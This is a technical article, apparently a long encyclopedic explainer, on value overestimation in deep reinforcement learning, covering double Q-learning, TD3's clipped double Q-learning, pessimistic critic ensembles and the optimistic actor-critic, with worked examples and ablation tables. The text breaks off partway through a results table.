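# Clipped double Q-learning and pessimistic ensembles against value overestimation in deep reinforcement learning

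## How a policy comes to exploit an overestimated value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its algorithms learn to estimate the reward that will follow from each available action, then favour the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates contain errors, picking the highest one favours actions whose reward is overestimated, and the agent's behaviour gradually shifts towards them. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced a remedy called clipped double Q-learning, in which the agent learns two estimates and uses the lower. Pessimistic ensembles extend the idea to larger sets of estimates, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty where the estimates disagree.

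### Values and targets in a small building

In a simple example, a robot starts in a hall, where a corridor leads to a junction. At the junction, it can turn left to a charging point, which always gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or right into a room with ten doors. Opening a door gives a random reward and ends the run. The average reward is zero for every door, but the robot starts without this information.

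The hall, the junction and the room are states. In each state the robot can take certain actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose among them. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Under the best policy, every door is worth 0, turning left is worth 1, turning right is worth 0, and walking from the hall to the junction is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

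The robot has to learn these numbers. Its learned estimate of Q is the critic, or Q-function. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, each experience consists of a state, an action, a reward r and a next state s′, and the algorithm moves the critic's estimate for that action a little way towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′ in the next state.

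Only r in this formula is observed. The rest is the critic's own estimate for the next state, and building one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. In a building this small, the critic can be a table with one entry per action. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, so each update also changes the estimates for other states, including those used in the next target. To limit this effect, algorithms usually compute targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that stays fixed for thousands of steps between updates.

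### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose the payments behind each door have a standard deviation of 2, and the robot has tried every door four times. The average of four tries has a standard error of 1 and is unbiased, and for any one door it is as likely to be too high as too low. But the target for turning right uses the highest of the ten averages, which nearly always comes from a door whose four payments happened to average more than its true mean.

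Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the size of this effect for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good and the errors are Gaussian with unit standard deviation, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. With ten options, the robot will therefore assign the room an average value of 1.54 when its true value is zero.

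*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that this result does not require the errors to be Gaussian or independent. If option i has the highest estimate and option j has the highest true value, then the estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most the true value of j. The error on i is therefore at least as large as the error on j. If the estimates are unbiased, the error on j averages zero, so the error on i averages zero or more.

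Overestimation is worst when the options are equally good, because a clear winner leaves less room for luck to affect the choice. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the effect look smaller. In the corrected results for three options, the overestimate is 0.85 when the true values are equal, and falls to 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 when neighbouring true values are one, two and three standard deviations apart.

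In reinforcement learning, the observation goes back to Thrun and Schwartz's *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). The errors they studied came from the function approximator, the neural network or other model that generalizes from visited states to others. If those errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all n actions in the next state are equally good, then the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.82γε for ten actions. They expected the overestimation to be close to this figure in navigation tasks, because many small movements lead to about equally good places, and well below it in board games, because few moves are good.

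Overestimation can occur even when rewards are not random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to exact samples of a known value function. They used ten equally good actions, with a slightly different set of sample points for each. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true function almost everywhere. Using a more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample point, increased this overestimation between the points.

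The robot's excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as many. In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound with the same dependence for a two-sided version of the junction, where each turn leads to its own set of noisy actions.

### How the excess travels backward

Suppose the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54. The target for turning right is then 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, which exceeds the certain reward of 1 on the left, so the robot turns right and on average collects nothing. In the corridor, the estimate for walking to the junction moves towards 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25, although its true value is 0.9. The corridor itself has no uncertainty, so this error comes from the room's estimates through bootstrapping.

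When an agent chooses among noisy value estimates at every step, each step adds its own overestimate. Thrun and Schwartz analysed this effect on a path to a goal with a reward of 1. Correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, and the agent reaches the goal by moving towards higher values. With n actions and errors of up to ε, suppose each step's estimate is too high by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) before discounting. Once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), states far from the goal appear more valuable than states near it. For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, this threshold is about 0.94, lower than the discount factors of 0.95 or 0.99 that later work commonly uses. The derivation assumes the worst case at every step, so it should not be read as a forecast, but the results from their simulated robot were consistent with it. Even with the best of the approximators they tried, learning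 failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. In one of the less successful variants, they often found values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value in the task could exceed 1.

Overestimating every value by the same amount does no harm. Adding 5 to every estimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, as both van Hasselt and colleagues and Döring and colleagues stress. Uneven overestimation is harmful because it can change the ranking, as at the junction, where the value of one branch is certain and the other is a collection of ten guesses.

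An agent that keeps exploring corrects some of its overestimates. It takes the action with the inflated estimate, receives an ordinary reward, and lowers the estimate, so that another action now has the highest one. An agent that learns from a fixed log of past runs never gets this correction.

### Selecting with one estimate, evaluating with another

The maximum in the target both selects an action and supplies that action's value. The same lucky draw determines both, so the luck inflates the target. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates the two steps. In the building, the robot would use two of its four tries at each door for an estimate A and the other two for an estimate B. It would then find the door with the highest A and use that door's B as its value. The luck that raised the door's A doesn't affect its B, so the value averages zero, as it should.

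The full algorithm keeps two tables, Q^A and Q^B, and picks at random which of them to update after each experience. When it picks Q^A, the target is

r + γ · Q^B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q^A(s′, ·),

and the roles swap when it picks Q^B. Under standard conditions both tables converge to the true optimal values.

Double Q-learning can underestimate values, a bias that Döring and colleagues describe as sometimes severe. When actions differ in value, A sometimes selects an inferior one, whose value B then estimates. If A and B are unbiased and independent, the average estimate over many draws can equal the value of the best action or fall below it, but never exceed it. In Döring and colleagues' two-sided example, ordinary Q-learning can fail on one side and double Q-learning on the other under the same settings.

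Van Hasselt demonstrated overestimation with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away, which is worth $0. Every bet returns it to the same table, so each update target includes the highest current estimate among all the bets. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with the standard step size valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different step-size schedule reduced this to around $9.60, which would still keep the agent gambling forever, while double Q-learning approached the right answer much faster. In a second experiment, in a small grid world, double Q-learning's value estimates for the starting state were hardly more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps. Its policies were still far better, because a good policy depends more on ranking the actions correctly than on estimating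 their values accurately.

Double DQN applied double Q-learning to neural networks. DQN, or deep Q-network, was DeepMind's program for learning Atari games from screen pixels, and its target network both selected and evaluated the next action. In Double DQN, the current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it, so no additional network is needed. When van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the discounted reward its policies earned, they found overestimation in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped as the estimates climbed to extreme levels. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly but still played optimally. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7, and from 47.5 to 88.4 when games began from positions taken from human play. In Centipede, however, the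 score fell from 63 to 21.

The target network is a poor substitute for an independent estimate, though, because it is a frozen copy of the current network from a few thousand steps earlier and retains most of the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two Q-functions on separate samples from the agent's stored experience. Each evaluated the other's choices, as in the 2010 algorithm. They measured less overestimation than in Double DQN and better scores on 47 of 57 Atari games, even though the two Q-functions shared most of one network.

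### What a minimum subtracts

Clipped double Q-learning takes a blunter approach and uses the lower of two estimates. How much this subtracts follows from the same statistics as the maximum. Let N critics estimate the value of one action, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation σ. For standard Gaussian variables, the probability that all N lie below x is Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the largest, and the expected value of the largest is

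c_N = N ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the Gaussian density. As Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, notes in setting out the general formula, symmetry makes the range between the expected smallest and largest equal to 2c_N. The expected smallest is therefore −c_N, and the lowest of N critics lies on average c_N·σ below the true value.

The lower of two critics' estimates equals their average minus half the distance between them, so taking the minimum already acts as a penalty on disagreement. If the critics' errors are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has standard deviation √2·σ and an average absolute value of 2σ/√π. The average penalty is half of that, about 0.56σ.

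*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values in Gaussian samples, gives the formula (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for larger N. The result is 0.56 for N = 2, 1.54 for N = 10 and 3.04 for N = 500. Going from two critics to 500 multiplies the computation by 250 and the amount subtracted by a little over five.

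This subtraction does not necessarily cancel the excess from maximizing. If the robot has two independent critics for each of the ten doors, scores each door by the lower of the two, and takes the highest score, the average result is about 0.67 by numerical integration, down from 1.54 but still too high. With four critics per door, the average is almost exactly zero. With ten, it is about −0.7, which underestimates the room's value. The right number of critics thus depends on how many actions are compared and how close they are in value, which the designer seldom knows.

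### Shared and individual error

All of this assumed that the critics err independently, but in practice they learn from the same experience. If door seven happened to give high rewards on all four tries, every critic trained on those tries will rate it highly, and even the lowest rating will be too high. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged this problem with their own two critics, which learned from the same store of past experience and used each other's estimates in their targets.

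It helps to write critic i's estimate as a sum:

Q_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s, a) + u_i(s, a).

Here b is the shared error, identical for all critics, and u_i is the individual error of critic i, independent of the others, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. Since b appears in every estimate, it passes through the minimum unchanged:

average of the lowest estimate = Q(s, a) + b(s, a) − c_N·σ_u.

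The minimum corrects only for the individual part of the error. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, σ_u is half the total standard deviation σ, so the minimum of two critics subtracts 0.28σ instead of 0.56σ, and the minimum of 500 subtracts 1.52σ instead of 3.04σ. If the whole error is shared, the critics' estimates are identical, the minimum subtracts nothing, and the robot's room is again worth 1.54, however many critics there are. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation has the same limit, because the spread between critics measures σ_u and does not depend on b.

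A large enough penalty can still outweigh b. But where σ_u is the same for all actions, the penalty lowers all their values equally, so they are still ranked by Q + b. Pessimism improves the choice of action only if the critics disagree more where their common error is large. That is plausible for actions far from the training data, where networks with different starting weights may extrapolate differently, but it has to be tested empirically.

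Errors shared across actions, rather than across critics, have the opposite effect. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, so their ranking stays the same and the overestimation that comes from choosing the best one shrinks. A shared error b is therefore harmful when it is common to the critics but differs from action to action.

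Thrun and Schwartz warned in a footnote that approximation errors are generally dependent and that the consequences are hard to quantify. One of the remedies they suggested in 1993 was to bias the approximator towards low predictions wherever data are sparse, for instance by adding artificial training points with low targets. This remedy does not rely on disagreement between value estimates.

In the algorithms that Fujimoto and colleagues studied, the policy is a neural network called the actor, and training shifts its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action and the next policy update reinforces it. A similar problem arises with reward proxies, the measurable or learned rewards that stand in for what a designer wants. For example, a policy trained against a flawed model of which answers human raters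 prefer moves towards answers that the model scores too highly. Taking the minimum of several reward models might limit the effect of their individual errors, but models that learn from the same raters can also share errors. The two problems differ in that further experience can correct a critic's error about a given reward, whereas a wrong reward stays wrong even when the agent estimates its value perfectly.

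## TD3: taking the lower of two critics

The robot at the junction could compare its options one by one because the room had only ten doors. A walking robot has to choose a torque for every joint, and each torque can take any value in a range, so no program can list all the actions and pick the one with the highest estimate. Actor-critic algorithms instead train a network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto and colleagues developed TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) from DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), then the leading algorithm of this kind.

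### Overestimation without an explicit maximum

DDPG's target is r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the actor's action in the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, the optimizer's curse applies to this target even though the formula contains no maximum over actions.

Imagine updating the same actor in two ways. One update follows the gradient of the learned critic and produces actor A. The other follows the gradient of the true value function, which nobody has in practice, and produces actor B. Both updates are small steps of equal length. Actor A moved in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest, so the critic rates A's actions at least as highly as B's. By the same reasoning, the true value of B's actions is at least that of A's. Now assume that the critic, on average, doesn't underrate B's actions. Then

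estimate for A ≥ estimate for B ≥ true value for B ≥ true value for A,

and the critic overestimates the actor it has just trained, or at best gets it exactly right. Ben-Haim's proof has the same shape, with the option that looks best in place of A and the option that is best in place of B.

The proof depends most on the last assumption. If the critic already underrates B's actions, the argument no longer holds, and the proof doesn't show what happens next. Without equal step lengths, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger condition, that the critic is right on average for every actor along a stretch of the path from the current one towards B. The proof also doesn't show how large the error is. It may be tiny in any single update, but they were concerned that it would build up over many updates.

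"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether DDPG's critic overestimates value by training DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs. It compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted reward the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the replay buffer (the store of past experience). DDPG's estimates were clearly too high on both robots, and clipped double Q-learning brought them much closer to the measured average.

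### Why the earlier remedies fell short

In the actor-critic equivalent of Double DQN, the current actor chooses the next action and the target critic scores it. In DDPG-style training, however, the target network follows the current one closely. With TD3's settings, each update moves the target weights 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, a lag of roughly 200 updates, and the actor itself changes slowly. The two networks are therefore too similar to give independent value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues measured about as much overestimation with this Double DQN variant as with plain DDPG.

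They next tried the 2010 version of double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics. Each actor trains against its own critic, and the other critic supplies the value in the target:

y₁ = r + γ · Q′₂(s′, π₁(s′)) and y₂ = r + γ · Q′₁(s′, π₂(s′)),

where the primes on Q mark target networks. This reduced the overestimation without removing it. The critics' errors are related, because they share a replay buffer and each other's targets. In some states the second critic will rate the first actor's action even higher than the first critic does. Since the first critic is usually too high already, swapping critics makes the target worse there.

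Later experiments on Atari games support this diagnosis. Nagarajan and colleagues found that two separate Q-networks overestimated much less than two that shared layers, and often underestimated. On 11 games, they randomly split the stored experience into two buffers, one for each Q-function, which again reduced overestimation substantially. But with separate networks, splitting the data hurt scores badly, presumably because each network had to generalize from less experience.

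### The clipped target

Fujimoto and colleagues kept the shared data and changed the target. If the second critic's estimate exceeds the first's, they cap it at the first's, which is the same as taking the lower of the two:

y = r + γ · min(Q′₁(s′, π(s′)), Q′₂(s′, π(s′))).

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the two target critics rate the next action at 50 and 46. Both critics then train towards 1 + 0.99 × 46 = 46.54. If the ratings were 50 and 57, the target would use the 50, as it would with the first critic alone. The clipped target can therefore never exceed the target from either critic alone.

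To save computation, TD3 uses one actor and gives both critics the same target. Despite its name, clipped double Q-learning therefore differs from double Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that double Q-learning gives each Q-function its own target, action choice and data, whereas the clipped version shares all three and then takes the minimum of the two estimates. TD3's critics have the same architecture and train on the same batches and targets, so they differ only because their starting weights are random.

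The convergence proof in the paper's appendix covers a finite problem in which the critics are tables, the agent tries every action infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. After each experience, the corresponding entries in both tables move the same fraction α of the way towards the same target, which multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α. As the gap approaches zero, taking the lower value makes less difference, and the method approaches ordinary Q-learning, which converges to the optimal values.

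So in a table, taking the minimum does no lasting harm, but the proof doesn't show that it helps. In the room with ten doors, both tables would end up with the same lucky averages. Fujimoto and colleagues say they update both critics together because their concern is approximation error rather than random rewards. Neural networks with different starting weights can keep disagreeing about actions between and beyond those in the data, and taking the minimum has an effect where they disagree.

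### The algorithm step by step

TD3 repeats the following loop, one round per time step.

1. The actor picks an action, and the algorithm adds a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that the agent explores. The agent acts and stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 100 stored experiences at random.
3. For each one, the target actor proposes an action in the next state. The algorithm adds fresh noise to it, with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5.
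4. Both target critics score this noisy action, and the lower score goes into the target. If the episode ended in a failure, such as a fall, the target is the reward alone.
5. Both critics take a gradient step towards the target.
6. In every second round, the actor takes a step in the direction that raises the first critic's estimate, and all the target networks move 0.5% of the way towards their current versions.

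The noise in step 3 is called target policy smoothing. A deterministic actor can settle on a narrow spike in the critic's estimates, where one exact torque has a high estimated value and nearby torques have ordinary ones. Adding noise averages the estimates over nearby actions, which flattens such spikes.

Step 6 delays the policy updates because the critic's errors accumulate. A critic never fits its targets exactly, and Fujimoto and colleagues show that its estimate equals the expected discounted reward minus the discounted sum of future misfits. At γ = 0.99, a misfit of −0.1 at every step would raise the estimate by 10. In a test on Hopper, they varied how fast the target network followed the current one. With a fixed actor, the estimates ended up similar at every speed. When the actor was learning as well, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. They concluded that the problem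 was updating the actor against a critic that hadn't settled, so they updated the critics twice for each actor update. A longer delay might have reduced the errors further, but with one critic update per time step it would have left the actor with too little training.

TD3 takes the minimum of the two critics only in step 4. In step 6, the actor trains against the first critic alone, so it can still learn to choose actions that this critic overestimates. The second critic limits how much those overestimates affect the targets.

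### What the ablation found

Fujimoto and colleagues removed and replaced TD3's three new components and tested each variant on four simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps. The table gives the average return at the end of training. "Retuned DDPG" is DDPG with their network design, learning settings and exploration method, but without the three new components.

| Variant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
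|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9533 | 3305 | 4565 | 4185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9793 | 1837 | 2579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9591 | 2407 | 4696 | 3754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8988 | 2393 | 4034 | 4155 |
| Double Q-learning in place of the minimum | 9434 | 1774 | 3100 | 2446 |
| Double DQN in place of the minimum | 10307 | 2156 | 3117 | 1092 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8401 | 1062 | 2362 | 564 |
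| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum | 6470 | 1134 | 3979 | 3819 |

Removing the minimum over the two critics from TD3 lowers the return by four fifths on Ant, a four-legged robot, and by over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. No other single removal lowers the return nearly as much on Ant or Walker2d. On Ant, adding only the minimum to retuned DDPG closes about 90% of the gap to full TD3.

On HalfCheetah, by contrast, removing the minimum raises TD3's return slightly, from 9533 to 9793. The standard deviation between TD3 runs in the paper's main comparison is about 860, so it is safer to read this difference as no effect. But adding the minimum to retuned DDPG lowers the HalfCheetah score from 8401 to 6470, and the best result on this robot comes from Double DQN, the variant that had barely reduced overestimation. The original DDPG scored 3163 in the same comparison, so most of TD3's advantage over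 it on HalfCheetah comes from the retuning.

The effect of taking the minimum also depends on the other components. On Hopper, it adds almost nothing to retuned DDPG, yet removing it from the full algorithm nearly halves the return. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each component's importance varies by task, but don't explain why HalfCheetah differs. They compare estimated and true values only on Hopper and Walker2d, so the link between less overestimation and higher returns on Ant is an inference from the scores.

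### Underestimation as the safer error

The lower of two noisy estimates is too low on average, as the previous section calculated. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this and call it "far preferable" to overestimation. Their reason is that the actor seeks out overrated actions, which carries the inflated values into the targets for earlier states, but avoids underrated ones, so low values mostly stay where they are. (An action that the agent avoids also produces no experience that could correct its estimate, which is the starting point for the optimistic actor-critic.)

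The argument works best for an action that the critics underrate relative to its alternatives. If they underrate every action in a state, the actor must still choose one, and the low value enters the targets for earlier states. When two critics have independent errors of standard deviation 1, taking their minimum lowers the estimate by 0.56 on average. At γ = 0.99, without an opposing bias, this would accumulate over repeated updates to a shortfall of about 55. As with overestimation, the shortfall distorts the ranking of actions only if it differs between them.

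Fujimoto and colleagues saw an advantage in how the minimum treats uncertain values: the more the critics' estimates vary, the lower their expected minimum. For example, two states may both be worth 100, with independent critic errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for the first state and 5 for the second. The expected minimum is about 99.4 for the first and 97.2 for the second, so the actor is trained to favor the state whose value is estimated more precisely. They expected this to make policy updates safer and targets more stable. None of their experiments tests this effect separately, and it depends on the critics disagreeing more where their estimates are less accurate.

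### Soft actor-critic and the pair of critics today

TD3's main rival was soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues also published in 2018. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, which sustains exploration. For the TD3 paper's main comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues tested an early version of SAC with only a quarter of the updates that Haarnoja's team had used, and it scored 655 on Ant against TD3's 4372. They add that a newer version of SAC had adopted the clipped pair of critics and was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

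An application paper on generating meshes of four-sided cells, *Dmsh* (2026), writes out the form that SAC now commonly takes. The target is

y = r + γ · [min(Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′)) − α · log π(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy and α sets the weight of the randomness bonus. The target needs no added noise, because a′ is already random. The actor trains to increase min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)) − α · log π(a | s), so here the minimum also shapes the actor's own objective. An action that only one critic overrates gains the actor nothing, whereas TD3's actor would pursue it if the first critic were the one in error.

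Training two critics and using the lower value remains common. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced MR.Q, a later algorithm that still does this when computing the target. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from fixed datasets, describes clipped double Q-learning as widely used and treats it as a practical form of pessimism. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) calls two critics the standard setup for learning from fixed datasets, and reports that its own method did about as well with two as with four. That test used only HalfCheetah datasets, and HalfCheetah was the robot on which taking the minimum made the least difference in 2018.

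*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) describes SAC's usual critics as a convention rather than a requirement, and notes that modern implementations learn either one or two. Its study of about 27,000 training runs included two variants with one critic instead of two. Both worked about as often as SAC under randomly chosen settings. On continuous-action tasks, one had a lower best score than SAC, and the other had a similar best score but was more sensitive to its settings. These variants also changed the quantity that the critic learns, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the second critic.

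A 2022 hypothesis held that, with discrete actions, taking the lower of the two critics' estimates makes SAC underestimate values and explore too little. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) tested this on a modified version of the algorithm and found that taking the minimum did no harm. For continuous control, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still argues that the minimum causes lasting underestimation when SAC's two critics disagree strongly, and adds a training penalty that pulls them closer together. The penalty does not force the critics to match, because the minimum has no effect unless they disagree.

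*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) makes the minimum adjustable by replacing it with the average of the two critics minus a coefficient times their absolute difference. A coefficient of 0.5 gives the minimum and a coefficient of 0 gives the average. The settings listed for its TD3 agent use 0. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) omits the minimum to keep its method simple.

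In the most direct recent test, *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots using many parallel simulations and batches of 32,768 experiences instead of TD3's 100. Over three runs per setting, taking the minimum of the two critics generally worked better across tasks than taking the average. Their networks had no layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and they cite earlier work in which the average did better when it was used. Even without layer normalization, they advise tuning the choice for each task.

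## Underestimation and lost exploration: the optimistic actor-critic

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted underestimation as the safer error, but it can still accumulate through the targets and keep the agent away from good actions.

### How a small shortfall accumulates

Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out the average error of a clipped target when the two critics' errors are Gaussian and correlated. If both errors have mean ε, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lower estimate is off by

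ε − σ · √((1 − ρ)/π)

on average. Independent critics with ε = 0 give the familiar shortfall of 0.56σ, and correlation reduces it. If the critics already overestimate, the minimum of two independent ones turns this into underestimation only when σ is more than about 1.8 times ε.

This shortfall enters every target. Let D be the average shortfall in the critics' own estimates. The lower of the two then falls short by D + 0.564σ, the target multiplies this by γ, and the critics train towards the result, so one round of training changes D to γ(D + 0.564σ). Starting from zero with γ = 0.99, D reaches 0.56σ after one round, 5.3σ after ten and 35σ after a hundred. It stops growing at

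D = γ · 0.564σ / (1 − γ) = 0.99 × 0.564σ / 0.01 ≈ 56σ.

For a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 100. Critic errors with a standard deviation of 1, or 1% of that value, would eventually lower the estimate to 44.

The calculation assumes that the critics fit each round of targets, that their errors stay independent and equally large in every state, and that the task never ends. It also leaves out the actor, which favors actions the critics overestimate and so raises the targets. If this adds 0.56σ at every step, the two biases cancel. The 56σ is therefore the underestimation from the minimum alone, and the underestimation in actual training may be far smaller.

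An equal shortfall of 56σ in every state would do no harm, because it would change neither the ranking of actions nor the slope of the critics' estimates, and the actor follows only that slope. The shortfall can mislead the actor when σ varies. Suppose two routes are worth 100 and 90, and the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 along the better route and 0.5 along the other. If the routes never meet, the estimates settle at about 44 and 62, and the actor learns to take the worse route.

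Even a constant σ lowers the estimates unevenly if episodes can end, because the target for a fall is the reward alone, with no estimate to lower. In the example with a reward of 1 per step, a σ of 2 would lower the estimated value of walking on to about −12, so falling over at once would look better.

Saglam and colleagues tested whether TD3 underestimates in practice by comparing its value estimates with the discounted rewards its policies earned during one million training steps. The estimates started too high and ended too low. On Ant the gap kept growing, whereas on Humanoid, a simulated human figure, it settled once the true values stopped rising. Fujimoto and colleagues had found estimates close to the true values on Hopper and Walker2d, so how much the minimum underestimates seems to depend heavily on the task.

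### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose one door in the robot's room gives an average reward of 1.5, and two critics estimate its value at 2.2 and 0.4. The lower estimate is worse than the certain reward of 1 at the charging point, so the robot turns left, never opens the door, and never corrects either estimate. If the critics had overestimated the door's value, the robot would have opened it and discovered the error.

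Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues call this problem pessimistic underexploration in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019). In continuous control, exploration noise makes the agent try mostly nearby actions. SAC's actor also learns how wide this noise should be. It starts with a broad distribution and shifts it toward actions that score higher on the lower of the two critics' estimates. At a peak, actions on either side score lower, so the distribution narrows. If the critics are wrong about the peak, only actions farther away would reveal the error, and a narrow policy rarely takes them. SAC's randomness bonus keeps the width from shrinking to zero, but it doesn't widen the search where the critics are wrong.

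There is little direct evidence for this. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower estimate and the policy for six randomly sampled states from SAC's training on Ant, and pointed to one as an example. The plots don't include the true values, so they don't show whether the peak was false.

Ciosek and colleagues describe a second inefficiency. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the agent samples equally on both sides of its preferred action. But the policy reached that action through many small updates, and earlier versions of the policy have already explored the side it came from.

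### Learning from one bound, exploring with another

Ciosek and colleagues' optimistic actor-critic (OAC) builds on SAC and its two critics. Let m be the average of the critics' estimates and d half the distance between them, which is also their standard deviation. The minimum is m − d, a lower confidence bound. OAC also computes an upper bound, m + βd, with β tuned to 4.66.

If the critics' estimates for one action are 50 and 46, then m is 48, d is 2, the lower bound is 46 and the upper bound is about 57. If both estimates for another action are 47, both bounds are 47. A pessimistic agent takes the second action, but an optimistic one tries the first because it could turn out to be much better.

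OAC uses the upper bound only to choose actions during training. At each step, it does the following.

1. The actor outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. The algorithm computes g, the gradient of the upper bound at μ, which gives the direction in which the upper bound rises fastest.
3. It shifts the mean to μ_E = μ + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg) and leaves the covariance unchanged.
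4. It draws an action from the shifted distribution, takes it, and stores the experience in the replay buffer.

The formula in step 3 maximizes a linear approximation of the upper bound while keeping the exploration policy within a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of δ from the actor's policy. Without this limit, the agent might try actions so extreme that they end the episode, or actions for which the linear approximation is no longer accurate.

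The limit is fairly loose, however. With a single action dimension, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations. The tuned value of √(2δ) is 6.86, so the exploration policy almost never picks an action that the actor would have picked.

The critics still train on the clipped target, so the upper bound affects them only through the data the agent collects. If an action looks good only on the upper bound, the agent can try it and correct the estimate, and the inflated value never enters a target. The actor also trains on a lower bound, but Ciosek and colleagues made its penalty adjustable and settled on m − 3.65d after tuning. OAC therefore explores more optimistically than SAC but trains its actor on a considerably more pessimistic estimate.

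Ciosek and colleagues argue that an upper bound is less likely to trap the agent. A smooth function that matches the true value near the current action, and lies above it elsewhere, can't have a false peak at that action. But m + βd can fall below the true value. Like the minimum, it depends on how much the critics disagree, which doesn't measure the error they share. If both critics underrate an action by the same amount, d is zero and the two bounds are equal, which gives OAC no more reason than SAC to try that action.

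### How much optimism helped

In Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, reached the best final performance on Hopper, and matched SAC on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, results varied too much between runs to rank the two. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, which they had not used for tuning. With four training updates per time step, OAC scored 5033 ± 147 and SAC 4586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals), although OAC's target networks also updated at a slightly different rate.

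To isolate the effect of optimism, one experiment shifted the exploration policy towards the lower bound instead of the upper one. Shifting towards the upper bound did better on Humanoid and made little or no difference on the other robots. On Ant, OAC worked well over a broad range of limits on the size of the shift. OAC reuses SAC's two critics, so a step takes no longer than in SAC.

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) later tested their method, TOP, alongside OAC, SAC and TD3, which they ran with default settings. The table gives average returns over ten runs after a million steps. Its last three rows are TD3 with one or both of TOP's components.

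| Algorithm | Humanoid | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5315 | 10815 | 2237 | 4984 | 3421 |
| OAC | 5349 | 11723 | 2896 | 4786 | 4761 |
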